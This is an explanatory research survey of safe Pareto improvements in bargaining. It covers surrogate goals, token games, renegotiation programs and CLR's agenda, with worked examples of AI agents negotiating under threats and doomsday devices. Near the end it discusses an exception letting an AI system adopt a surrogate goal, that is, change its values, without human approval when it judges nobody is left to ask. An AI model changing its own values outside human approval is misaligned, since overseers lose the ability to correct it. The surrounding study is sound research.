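### What makes an improvement safe

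A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none worse off, whatever their original strategies within a stated class. Let p be a list of strategies, one per party, and let P be the class of lists under consideration. If party i gets the payoff ui(p) when everyone follows p, a transformation f that replaces each p with new strategies f(p) is an SPI on P if:

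ui(f(p)) ≥ ui(p) for every party i and every p in P

DiGiovanni and colleagues use this general form. The condition has to hold for every p, so a change that helps on average may not meet it. For example, A and B could agree in advance to toss a coin between the two deals, which gives A 0.625 and B 0.375 on average. Both do much better than in war, but if A would have insisted and B would have conceded, A gets 0.075 less than it would have without the agreement. A will refuse to sign if it expects B to concede, and it can pretend to expect this even when it expects war.

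The weapons ban improves the payoffs from war and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. It is therefore a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if A and B make the same choices as they would have without the ban, but not if they reconsider because of it. "Safe" means only that neither side does worse than it otherwise would have, so an SPI may still leave some risk of a destructive war.

### Delegates who play a different game

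*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gave the first formal account of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In its main example, the Demand Game, the countries Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each chooses whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, which gives the invader a payoff of 5 and the victim −5. Each country therefore does better with an army whatever the other does. If both raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

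Each government leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts to bargain better than it could itself. The governments don't know what the commissions will do, and even brilliant negotiators may fail to settle on the same equilibrium. But the governments can change the instructions they give, telling their commissions to raise no army, to choose only between demanding and yielding, and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. A government could enforce the last instruction by paying its commissioners as little after a clash of demands as it would after a war.

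| Commissions' choices | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue without armies | What the countries get without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

*Aliceland's payoff comes first.*

The argument that this is an SPI uses two assumptions about the commissions:

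- *They ignore strictly dominated options.* An option is strictly dominated if another is better whatever the other side does. Commissions with the original instructions never choose to go unarmed, and removing that option would not change their other choices.
- *They play equivalent games in the same way.* Two games are equivalent if we can turn one into the other by renaming the options and changing the zero and unit of each party's payoffs. This assumption applies once the dominated options are gone.

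The second and third columns of the table are identical, so the commissions will make the same demands without armies as with them. A clash of demands now gives each country 1 instead of −3, and no other result changes, so each government can see that the new instructions can't leave it worse off, however likely a clash is. If the commissions played the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and under the old instructions war would follow in one case in sixteen. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

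Neither government could safely give these instructions alone, because the other could send an army. Each therefore tells its commission to follow the new instructions only if the other government has given matching ones, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that parties with conditional commitments of this kind can play any SPI in equilibrium if the original way of playing gives each party at least what it could secure against opponents trying to hurt it. Such an arrangement can therefore be stable, but there are usually many other equilibria.

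A second theorem describes all the SPIs that this approach can produce. A new game is an SPI on the original exactly when we can link every outcome of the original to the outcomes that might replace it, and every replacement is at least as good for everyone. To prove that a design is safe, we therefore establish these links and compare payoffs one outcome at a time.

Finding such a design can be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI based on their two assumptions is *NP-complete*, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only moderately with the size of the game. The difficulty comes from searching the full game for a better copy of the part that delegates would play. If that part is small, a computer can try every possibility, which takes at most a few thousand steps for the Demand Game.

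Sometimes only one party has to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots choose between two projects and share a resource that the second robot guards. The first robot does better by stealing the resource whatever the second does, so the second guards it closely and both work less efficiently. The owners get 2 and 4 or 4 and 2, depending on the project, if the robots pick the same one, and 1 each if they pick different ones. The first owner can forbid theft and tell its robot to choose a project as if the old payoffs applied. The second robot then has no reason to guard the resource closely. The owners get 3 and 5 or 5 and 3 when the projects match, and at least 2 each when they don't.

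The assumption about equivalent games is the more doubtful of the two. People respond to labels and context as well as payoffs, as the experiments on focal points showed. A commissioner who knows that no soldiers will die may demand the desert more readily, even if the pay scale treats a clash as a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context belongs in the description of the game, so the two games would not be equivalent. The theorem then still holds, but designers would have to check whether their delegates react to the context. The assumption about dominated options also becomes implausible if the delegates can make their own commitments or expect to meet again.

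### Surrogate goals

The commissions in the Demand Game have to treat a harmless clash as a disaster. An agent that expects threats could do something similar on its own by adopting a *surrogate goal*, an additional goal meant to make threats target it instead of what the agent originally cares about.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed giving an agent an additional goal, with no value of its own, to draw threats away from the agent's other goals. For example, the agent might start to care whether anyone makes a platinum sphere of a particular size. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* dates Baumann's post to 2017 and traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld the year before. Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

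Suppose a threatener demands 2 units from a target and threatens to destroy something the target values at 10. The threatener would lose 1 by carrying out the threat, but has committed to doing so whenever the target refuses. The target gives in 70% of the time. Now suppose the target adopts the surrogate goal and gives in just as often to threats to make the sphere. The threatener would lose only 0.9 by making it.

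| Threat | Target's average loss | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Against the original goal | 4.4 | 1.10 |
| Against the surrogate goal | 1.4 | 1.13 |

*The target's loss is in terms of its original goal.*

The threatener switches to threatening the sphere because that threat works just as often and harms the threatener less when it fails. The target concedes as much as before, but when a threat fails, it no longer loses anything it originally cared about.

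The target must respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it gave in to threats about the sphere only 60% of the time, the threatener would expect 0.84 from them and would go back to threatening the original goal. If it gave in 80% of the time, the threatener would expect 1.42, and others who had not thought threats worthwhile might start making them. Baumann calls the second requirement *threatener-neutrality*, meaning that the surrogate goal should not make threats more or less profitable.

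The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda defines the requirement without assuming that the agent changes its goals. It calls a policy *concession-equivalent* if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. The original threat in this comparison costs the threatener slightly more to carry out, about 1.11 times as much (1 ÷ 0.9) in the example. The small discount on the surrogate threat compensates the threatener for the risk that the target doesn't really care about the sphere. An agent could therefore adopt such a policy for responding to threats without changing its other preferences.

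Surrogate goals become harder to design when the parties know less about each other, which is the first obstacle Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models a threatener that alone knows what it would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to its reputation. Suppose that some threateners would lose 0.5 by attacking the original goal and others would lose 1.5, while all of them would lose 0.9 by making the sphere. If the target gives in to every threat 70% of the time, the first group expects 1.25 from threatening the original goal and only 1.13 from threatening the surrogate, so it keeps threatening the original goal. To make this group switch, the target would have to give in to surrogate threats more than 74% of the time. But the second group would then also expect at least 1.25, up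 from 0.95 before the target adopted the surrogate goal, so the target can't deflect every threat without making some more profitable.

Designers would also have to make an agent follow such a policy reliably. Researchers have tried to make a language-model agent react to threats to burn money as it reacts to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning the model, or surrounding it with software that steers its responses, achieved this more precisely than written instructions alone. These tests examined only the target's behaviour, and threateners would also need to believe that this behaviour will last.

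### Settling the fight by simulation

Two parties that would otherwise fight for a prize could agree to act on the result of a simulated war. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* describes two countries that dispute a territory and trust the same war simulator. They run it once and give the whole territory to the winner, so a country that wins 60% of simulations has a 60% chance of getting it. As in Powell's lottery, both sides avoid the losses from fighting.

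If A and B in the insist-or-concede game agree to use the simulator whenever both insist, a clash is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B. If each still insists 60% of the time, they expect 0.616 and 0.384, and nothing is wasted. If they reconsider their choices given the simulator, both always insist and get 0.60 and 0.40. This also wastes nothing, and both do better than in the original mixed equilibrium. But it is not safe, because A would have received 0.70 if it could have counted on B to concede. A therefore has good reason to refuse the simulator unless B's demands stay the same.

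Both sides prefer the simulation to war as long as A's chance of winning it is inside the bargaining range, between 50% and 75%, so the simulator does not have to be exactly right.

The loser must also be bound to honour the result, and Powell thought states could not ensure this. AI agents might manage it if each could verify that the other's code, and any successor's code, would hand over the prize.

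Private information is a more serious weakness. The simulator needs accurate data about both sides' forces, and each side gains by appearing stronger. If A exaggerates its strength enough to raise its simulated chance of winning from 60% to 70%, it gains an extra tenth of the territory on average. A side with a secret advantage may also refuse to take part. Suppose B has a new weapon that cuts A's true chance of winning to 30%. B then expects 0.55 from a real war and only 0.40 from a simulation that omits the weapon. B could reveal the weapon, but that might help A prepare a defence in case the arrangement broke down.

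The Center on Long-Term Risk names two historical customs as possible precedents for SPIs. In *single combat*, a fight between one champion from each army took the place of a battle. In *counting coup*, practised by Native American peoples of the Great Plains, a warrior won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. Both customs replaced some killing with a less harmful contest.

The resemblance is limited. A champion's chance of winning may differ greatly from the army's. If A's army would win 60% of the time but its champion only 40%, A would rather have the battle. The losing champion's army could also fight anyway, as the Trojans do in the *Iliad* after Menelaus defeats Paris. Counting coup mainly earned a warrior prestige and took place alongside lethal fighting, so it did not necessarily settle what the groups were fighting over. Neither custom required the parties to make the same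 demands they would have made without it.

### Commitments that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and altered instructions work only if others can verify how an agent will make its decisions. That may be impossible when the decision-makers are people or governments. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore look for safe Pareto improvements based on promises that an observer can check by watching what the players do.

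The simplest design is a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice the lawyer negotiates a contract with Bob. Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by hiding loopholes in the text, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is worse for both than a complex one without loopholes. If Alice publicly promises to use no loopholes, and would be disgraced if anyone found one, Bob can accept a more complex contract. They can still disagree about price and may still fail to reach a favourable agreement, but every possible result of their haggling now gives each of them a payoff exactly 1 higher than before.

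In a *token game*, the players write down moves that have no effect in themselves, reveal them at the same time, and then act in the real dispute according to a plan they agreed in advance. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, melting ice has opened a seaway between two countries. Each can claim all of the seaway or only the disputed part, either by announcement or by sending its navy. Claiming all of it causes an international outcry if the other country claims only the disputed part, so by default both claim only that part.

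| Choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Suppose each country expects the other to back down, and so expects 5. No single agreement can satisfy both, because the most they can both get is 3.5. The token game satisfies them because it improves every outcome or leaves it unchanged. If only the first country writes "navy", a lottery gives it a 2/3 chance of claiming the whole seaway by navy while the second claims it by announcement, and a 1/3 chance of the reverse. The navy role is worth 8 and the announcement role −1, so on average the first country gets 5 and the second gets 2. If both write "navy", a coin toss decides between a peaceful joint claim and a real naval war.

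The countries keep some risk of a real war to preserve their incentives. The token game moves every payoff 40% of the way towards 5, so a payoff of v in the default game becomes 0.6v + 2. This shrinks every gain or loss from changing strategy by 40%, so the two games are equivalent and the countries should make the same choices in both. The weapons ban, by contrast, improved only the outcome in which both insist, which made insisting more attractive.

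Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a strict limit on token games in two-player disputes. If two or more of the outcomes that could occur by default are already Pareto-optimal, meaning that nothing available would help one player without hurting the other, no token game with different payoffs can both preserve the incentives and be safe. The Pareto-optimal outcomes must keep their payoffs, and a rescaling like 0.6v + 2 that leaves two different payoffs unchanged must leave every payoff unchanged, so it can't improve the war outcome. In the insist-or-concede game, every outcome except war is Pareto-optimal, so token games can't help A and B. They can't improve the Demand Game either, although new instructions to the commissions can, because delegates may pursue payoffs that differ from what the countries really get. Where token games do work, they are easier to find, because a computer can quickly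 decide whether a safe one exists.

The limit disappears if both players can prove what they would have done by default. They could then agree to replace only the war, and an SPI exists whenever some default outcome leaves room for improvement. Players can rarely prove this, though a player who had already arranged to copy some public figure's decision might be able to.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds three abilities to token games. The first is destroying some of one's own payoff. This can help when the only way to improve an outcome for one player also benefits the other, which would change the other's incentives. If the second player destroys its extra benefit, its incentives stay the same. The second is paying each other, which makes more combinations of payoffs available.

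The third is selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token outcome. In a simple version, if A and B both write "insist", they settle peacefully and give the outsider the 0.25 they save by not fighting. This leaves them with 0.50 and 0.25, as in a war, so neither has a new reason to insist. An outsider who expects both to insist 36% of the time will pay up to 0.09 for this contract. If A and B split that price equally before they choose, each is better off by 0.045 in every outcome. Their average payoffs rise to 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to the full value of 1.

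Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such arrangements exist under very mild conditions, essentially whenever the total payoff varies across outcomes. However, A and B might secretly agree not to both insist once they have sold the contract, and an outsider who suspected this would pay less for it.

They also tested the methods on randomly generated games. The new abilities, especially payments between players, made SPIs considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods had. These results may not carry over to real disputes, where payoffs may follow patterns that random numbers rarely produce. In a dispute over a fixed stake, for example, every peaceful division may already be Pareto-optimal, as it is for A and B.

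## When would each agent accept a safe Pareto improvement?

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) leaves no party worse off if all of them adopt it. But each party decides for itself whether to adopt the SPI, and its decision may affect what the others demand. So a party can have good reason to refuse a change that would help everyone.

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AI systems, A and B, negotiate over the values they will build into a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share of those values whatever B does. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets off the device. Both would have preferred an ordinary struggle for control, so they could agree in advance not to use the device if their demands clash.

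A might still refuse this agreement for any of three reasons:

- *B may take part and demand more.* Without the device, a clash costs B less, so B may raise its demand from 80% to 90%.
- *B may stay out and demand more.* B may keep the device and treat A's interest in a softer outcome as a sign that A will give way.
- *A and B may insist on different SPIs.* Many outcomes are better for both than the device. If A will replace it only with an even split, and B only with a split that gives B 80%, they face their original bargaining problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*.

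### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for a safe Pareto improvement that each agent would choose on its own. Each agent submits the program that maximizes its expected payoff, given its beliefs about the other agent's program, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Their solution is a *renegotiation program*. It contains a default program, which makes the agent's demands, and a proposal for what to do if the two defaults would produce a wasteful result. A's program works like this:

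```
Read B's program.
If B's program does not renegotiate:
    run A's default program against it.
If B's program renegotiates:
    work out what the two default programs would do to each other.
    If both programs propose the same improvement on that result:
        carry out A's part of the improvement.
    Otherwise:
        carry out A's part of the default result.
```

Let each agent's payoff from a deal be its share of the successor's values. Suppose the doomsday device gives each agent −1, and a struggle without the device is so destructive that each expects 0, the same as if the other side got everything. Both agents propose this struggle as the improvement.

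| | B uses only its default | B renegotiates |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses only its default** | −1, −1 (device) | −1, −1 (device) |
| **A renegotiates** | −1, −1 (device) | 0, 0 (struggle) |

*A's payoff comes first in each cell.*

A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. Renegotiation changes only what happens when these demands conflict. If A had demanded 20% by default, the demands would have been compatible, and the agents would have split the values 20 to 80 with or without renegotiation.

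To decide whether to add renegotiation to its default, A can compare the two versions of its program against every program it thinks B might use:

1. If B's program does not renegotiate, A's program runs its default and gets the same payoff as before.
2. If B's program renegotiates but proposes something else, both programs carry out the default result, and A again gets the same payoff.
3. If the proposals match, both agents do at least as well as under the default result, and usually better.

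A therefore never loses by adding renegotiation, even if it is badly wrong about which program B will use, as long as B's program doesn't punish A for being willing to renegotiate. But an agent that is sure the proposals won't match gains nothing by adding renegotiation, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent chooses to renegotiate.

### Proposing sets of outcomes

This argument assumes that the first two reasons for refusing don't apply, and it doesn't address the SPI selection problem. If A proposes an even split and B proposes 20 to 80, the device goes off because the proposals differ.

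DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, the agents adopt an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both. Suppose A accepts any outcome that is better than the device and gives B at most 0.5, while B accepts any outcome that is better than the device and gives A at most 0.2. The best outcome in the overlap gives A 0.2 and B 0.5. They can reach it with a lottery in which A gets everything 20% of the time, B gets everything 50% of the time, and they struggle for control the other 30%. Some value is lost, but the agents avoid the device without having to name the same outcome.

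When the overlap contains several such outcomes, the programs need a shared rule for choosing one. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule doesn't restart the bargaining, because the agents can reproduce any result under any rule by changing their sets. In the simplest case, both name only the outcome that another rule would have chosen. Neither agent therefore has a reason to prefer one rule over another, just as neither has a reason to prefer one programming language. They still have to use the same rule, which could be difficult if their developers never spoke to each other.

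### How much should A offer?

A's set in the last example may be too generous to B. B gets 0.5 after a clash, the same as it would have got by accepting an even split. So B loses nothing by demanding 80% from this A, and it might instead face a softer opponent who agrees.

A can avoid rewarding high demands by offering B no more after a clash than B would get by giving in completely, which is 0 in this example. If B limits its offers to A in the same way, the sets overlap at the struggle without the device, which gives both agents 0.

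A deal is efficient if no other outcome is better for both agents. In general, each agent has an efficient deal that it likes least. The *Pareto meet minimum* is the pair of payoffs that the agents get from their own least preferred efficient deals. The main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, each agent is willing to use a program that guarantees both agents at least these payoffs if the other agent does the same.

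Adding the fallback to its set could leave A worse off. Suppose the programs would already have agreed on an outcome worth 0.4 to A and −0.1 to B, because B would accept a small loss to avoid the device. If A added the struggle to its set, the selection rule might choose the struggle instead, and A would lose 0.4. A's program therefore first calculates what the two programs would otherwise have done. It then adds only outcomes that leave A at least as well off and, if B would have got less than 0, raise B to 0. In this example, those outcomes are worth at least 0.4 to A and exactly 0 to B.

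The proof considers any program that A thinks B might use, and asks whether adding these outcomes could hurt A:

1. *B's program never renegotiates.* The added outcomes make no difference, provided that B's program does not treat A worse for offering them.
2. *B's program renegotiates but accepts none of the added outcomes.* The agents do what they would have done anyway, provided that B's program does not remove anything from its own set in response.
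3. *B's program accepts some of them.* Every added outcome is at least as good for both agents as what they would otherwise have got, so A does no worse. This step needs a selection rule that never leaves an agent worse off when the only new options are better for both.

B can reason the same way. When both agents add these outcomes, their sets overlap at an outcome that gives each at least its guaranteed minimum.

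### What the guarantee is worth

The guarantee is worth much more in some disputes than in others. The table shows its value in the example above and three earlier ones.

| Dispute | Payoffs if demands clash | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Values of the successor | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Choosing a meeting time | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Insist or concede | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.30 |
| Territory that A and B can divide freely | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.50, 0.25 |

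In the meeting example, the guarantee is as good as the third time slot. In the insist-or-concede game, each side gets at least what it would have got by conceding to an insistent opponent. A and B could reach those payoffs with a lottery that leads to war 60% of the time and to each of the two deals 20% of the time, which is better than certain war but still leaves a lot of fighting.

The guarantee adds nothing in the freely divisible territory, because each state's least preferred efficient deal gives the other side all the territory, which is worse for that state than war. The theorem therefore helps when a clash would be worse for both sides than complete surrender, as with a doomsday device. In most of the wars that Fearon and Powell studied, the states would rather fight than surrender, so the theorem does not help them.

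DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents may end up barely above the guaranteed minimum, however many times they renegotiate. Suppose each agent thinks that the other will very probably accept almost nothing after their demands clash. Each then offers the other almost nothing, and both end up with little more than 0. Their demands are incompatible again, this time over the fallback, but the guaranteed minimum limits their losses.

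### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes *simultaneous commitment*, meaning that each agent chooses its program without being able to influence the other's choice. A can therefore compare two versions of its own program while holding B's fixed. If B could wait to see A's program, or A could broadcast its program first, this comparison would leave out B's reaction. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument holds without this assumption, but its researchers still need to check this more precisely.

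A must also believe that B's program will not punish it, which is the condition in the first two steps of the proof. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that A has reason to believe this if B renegotiates, because the added outcomes never make B better off at A's expense, so B gains nothing by making its own set less favourable to A.

The belief is harder to defend for a B that refuses to take part. B might check only whether A uses SPIs, and demand more if A does. It might avoid examining A's program more closely because an agent that responds to fine details gives others a way to exploit it. A would then lose by being willing to renegotiate, even though nothing in A's program offers B anything extra. James Faville and Lukas Finnveden raised this possibility, and the Center plans to study how much it weakens the result.

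Finally, the agents need *verifiable counterfactual behaviour*, meaning that each can check what the other would have done in situations that never arise, such as a clash between the two defaults. If A could see only that B demands 80%, it couldn't rule out that B would have demanded only 70% without the SPI. Reading the code could solve this for simple programs, but it is much harder to prove what a large neural network would do in a hypothetical case.

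Surrogate goals might need less proof. If B gives an AI system a surrogate goal and leaves all the bargaining to it, A may only have to verify that the system has that goal. The Center has not yet established whether verifying that would be enough.

### A flaw in the fallback offer

The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks that the algorithm DiGiovanni and colleagues published in 2025 makes one of the theorem's assumptions doubtful. The algorithm makes its fallback offer to any opponent that renegotiates, however aggressively. Finnveden pointed out that such an opponent has little to lose by becoming more aggressive.

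Suppose B can name either a moderate set or a tougher one. A is sure to accept the moderate set, which gives both agents 0.3. The tougher set gives B 0.7 if A accepts it. B can't fully predict A's set, because A's set depends in turn on B's, and B estimates a one-half chance that A will accept the tougher set.

| A's offer after a failed renegotiation | B's average payoff from the moderate set | B's average payoff from the tougher set |
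|---|---|---|
| None, so the device goes off | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| The struggle, whatever B does | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| The struggle, but only if B has not toughened its set because of the offer | 0.30 | −0.15 |

If the fallback is unconditional, B does better with the tougher set. B could then write a program that uses the tougher set against any opponent that makes the offer and the moderate set against everyone else. Making the offer would then leave A worse off, which contradicts the second step of the proof.

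The last row gives the Center's proposed repair, a conditional offer. B would lose the fallback if it toughened its set, so it would have no reason to toughen it. As of April 2026, the Center thought this repair looked straightforward but had not formally confirmed that it works. The theorem gives good reason to think that agents could protect themselves from the worst outcomes in this way, but it is not a finished design until someone confirms the repair.

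### An improvement on which alternative?

Oesterheld has pointed to a gap in the case for SPIs. An SPI is better for everyone than a particular class of default strategies, but it doesn't follow that an agent should use it rather than some third strategy that is neither a default nor an improved version of one.

In the earlier threat example, a surrogate goal reduces the target's average loss from the default of 4.4 to 1.4. The target would do even better if it could convince everyone that it never gives in, because it would then lose nothing.

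One reply is to find a change that improves every possible strategy, so that no third strategy is left out. DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt this by letting an agent add renegotiation to any program, including one that never gives in. Oesterheld discusses another reply, in which the target first adopts the surrogate goal and only then decides how to respond to threats. If it decides never to give in and meets a threatener that has already committed itself, it loses 10 without the surrogate goal and nothing with the goal. The surrogate goal therefore helps whether the target later chooses to be firm or to give in often.

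This second reply works only if having the surrogate goal does not make the later decision worse. Vojta Kovarik's *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* (2021) makes "unrealistic framing" its main objection, and the Center on Long-Term Risk relates this to a worry about foresight. A model can add an SPI to a dispute and hold everything else fixed, but real parties may know years in advance that they will be able to use one. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who will let an AI system with a surrogate goal manage their resources in twenty years. If they make many decisions differently in the meantime because they expect that protection, others may suffer.

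### When protection encourages higher demands

When the weapons ban made war less destructive, A and B insisted more often. Similarly, an agent that expects to use an SPI may choose a higher demand beforehand, even if the SPI itself leaves that demand unchanged. Economists call this kind of risk-taking *moral hazard*.

Suppose B is deciding whether to demand 50% or 60% of the successor's values. A is certain to accept a demand for 50%, but there is a 15% chance that a demand for 60% is incompatible with A's own demand. If incompatible demands lead to the device, demanding 60% is worth 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.36 to B, so B demands 50%. If they lead only to the struggle, demanding 60% is worth 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51, so B demands 60%.

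The SPI is still safe in the technical sense, because once B has decided to demand 60%, A does better with the SPI than without it. But A gets only 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34 on average, compared with 0.50 if no SPI had been available. A would therefore gain by proving in advance that it will never take part in one.

Agents can prevent this by taking part only if the other side's demand meets some condition. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidates:

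- *Participation independence.* B demands what it would have demanded if A had not taken part.
- *Foreknowledge independence.* B demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that A would not take part.

B can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose B is at least 94% sure that A will take part, which is enough to make demanding 60% instead of 50% worthwhile, so B writes a program that demands 60% from everyone. A faces the same demand whether or not it takes part, so B satisfies participation independence. But B would have demanded only 50% if it had known that A would stay out, so it violates foreknowledge independence.

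If B makes the same demand whether or not A takes part (participation independence), A does not weaken its bargaining position by taking part. In the example, A gets 0.34 if it takes part and 0.85 × 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.19 if it doesn't. Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence when agents commit simultaneously, because B chooses its default without seeing A's choice, and that default makes the same demand of everyone.

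The Center considers the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers think the condition is important. The condition prevents an SPI from backfiring when others refuse to use it. Without it, B might demand 60% because it expects A to take part. If A then refused, that demand would create a 15% risk of the device going off, which a demand for 50% would have avoided. The condition also removes A's reason to rule out SPIs in advance, since B would ask for 50% whatever A had announced.

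Foreknowledge independence would be harder to arrange, because it covers every decision an agent makes while expecting to have an SPI. It also affects when an agent should adopt a surrogate goal. A system that already has the goal when it chooses its demands cares about the threats they may provoke, whereas a developer that chooses the demands first and plans to add the goal later isn't harmed in the same way by those threats.

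### Decisions that could rule out SPIs

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) starts from the view that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without outside help. CLR worries that earlier systems or their developers could accidentally make this impossible, which it calls *lock-out*.

In one kind of lock-out, agents could still carry out an SPI but no longer have a reason to agree to one. For instance, a developer might commit its system to a set of demands before giving it a surrogate goal. If surrogate goals work only when they come before other commitments, as Oesterheld suggests, other agents would then have reason to reject the surrogate goal. Order could also matter if agents that move second have less reason to accept an SPI than agents that commit at the same time.

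In the other kind, agents would like to use an SPI but can't. Suppose developers sensibly forbid a system to change its values without human approval, in case it adopts harmful goals. If a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could give that approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone. It considers the added risk minimal, but the exception would depend on the system correctly judging both that nobody is left to ask and that the new goal is only a surrogate.

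The Center hopes to turn a collection of such cases into a checklist for developers. The checklist would help less if most of the danger comes from broader pressures, such as commitment races, because someone rushing to commit first may not consult it.

The Center's planned tests of current language models would look for several kinds of mistake:

- recommending a commitment that rules out SPIs, including when a user asks for one
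- failing to suggest an SPI where one would clearly help
- misunderstanding what an SPI is, or refusing one because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives
- treating questions that experts still dispute as settled
- making a high-stakes commitment without looking for relevant information when there is time to do so

The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between models that can delegate to other agents. Researchers would also check whether simple measures help, such as giving a model written material about SPIs. A model that improves after reading the material may only be repeating it, so the more realistic negotiations should give better evidence. The Center is also wary of discouraging commitments in general, because a model that hesitates too much might delay a commitment that an SPI depends on.

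A separate benchmark would measure how well models can do research on SPIs, for example by finding errors in theoretical claims. The Center's researchers have found current models mostly poor at this, even with extensive background material, but they describe this finding as anecdotal. They plan to keep the benchmark internal for now, in case training on it improved models' general reasoning in ways that others could misuse. The agenda links to one preliminary example of a model's mistake but gives no results from either set of tests.
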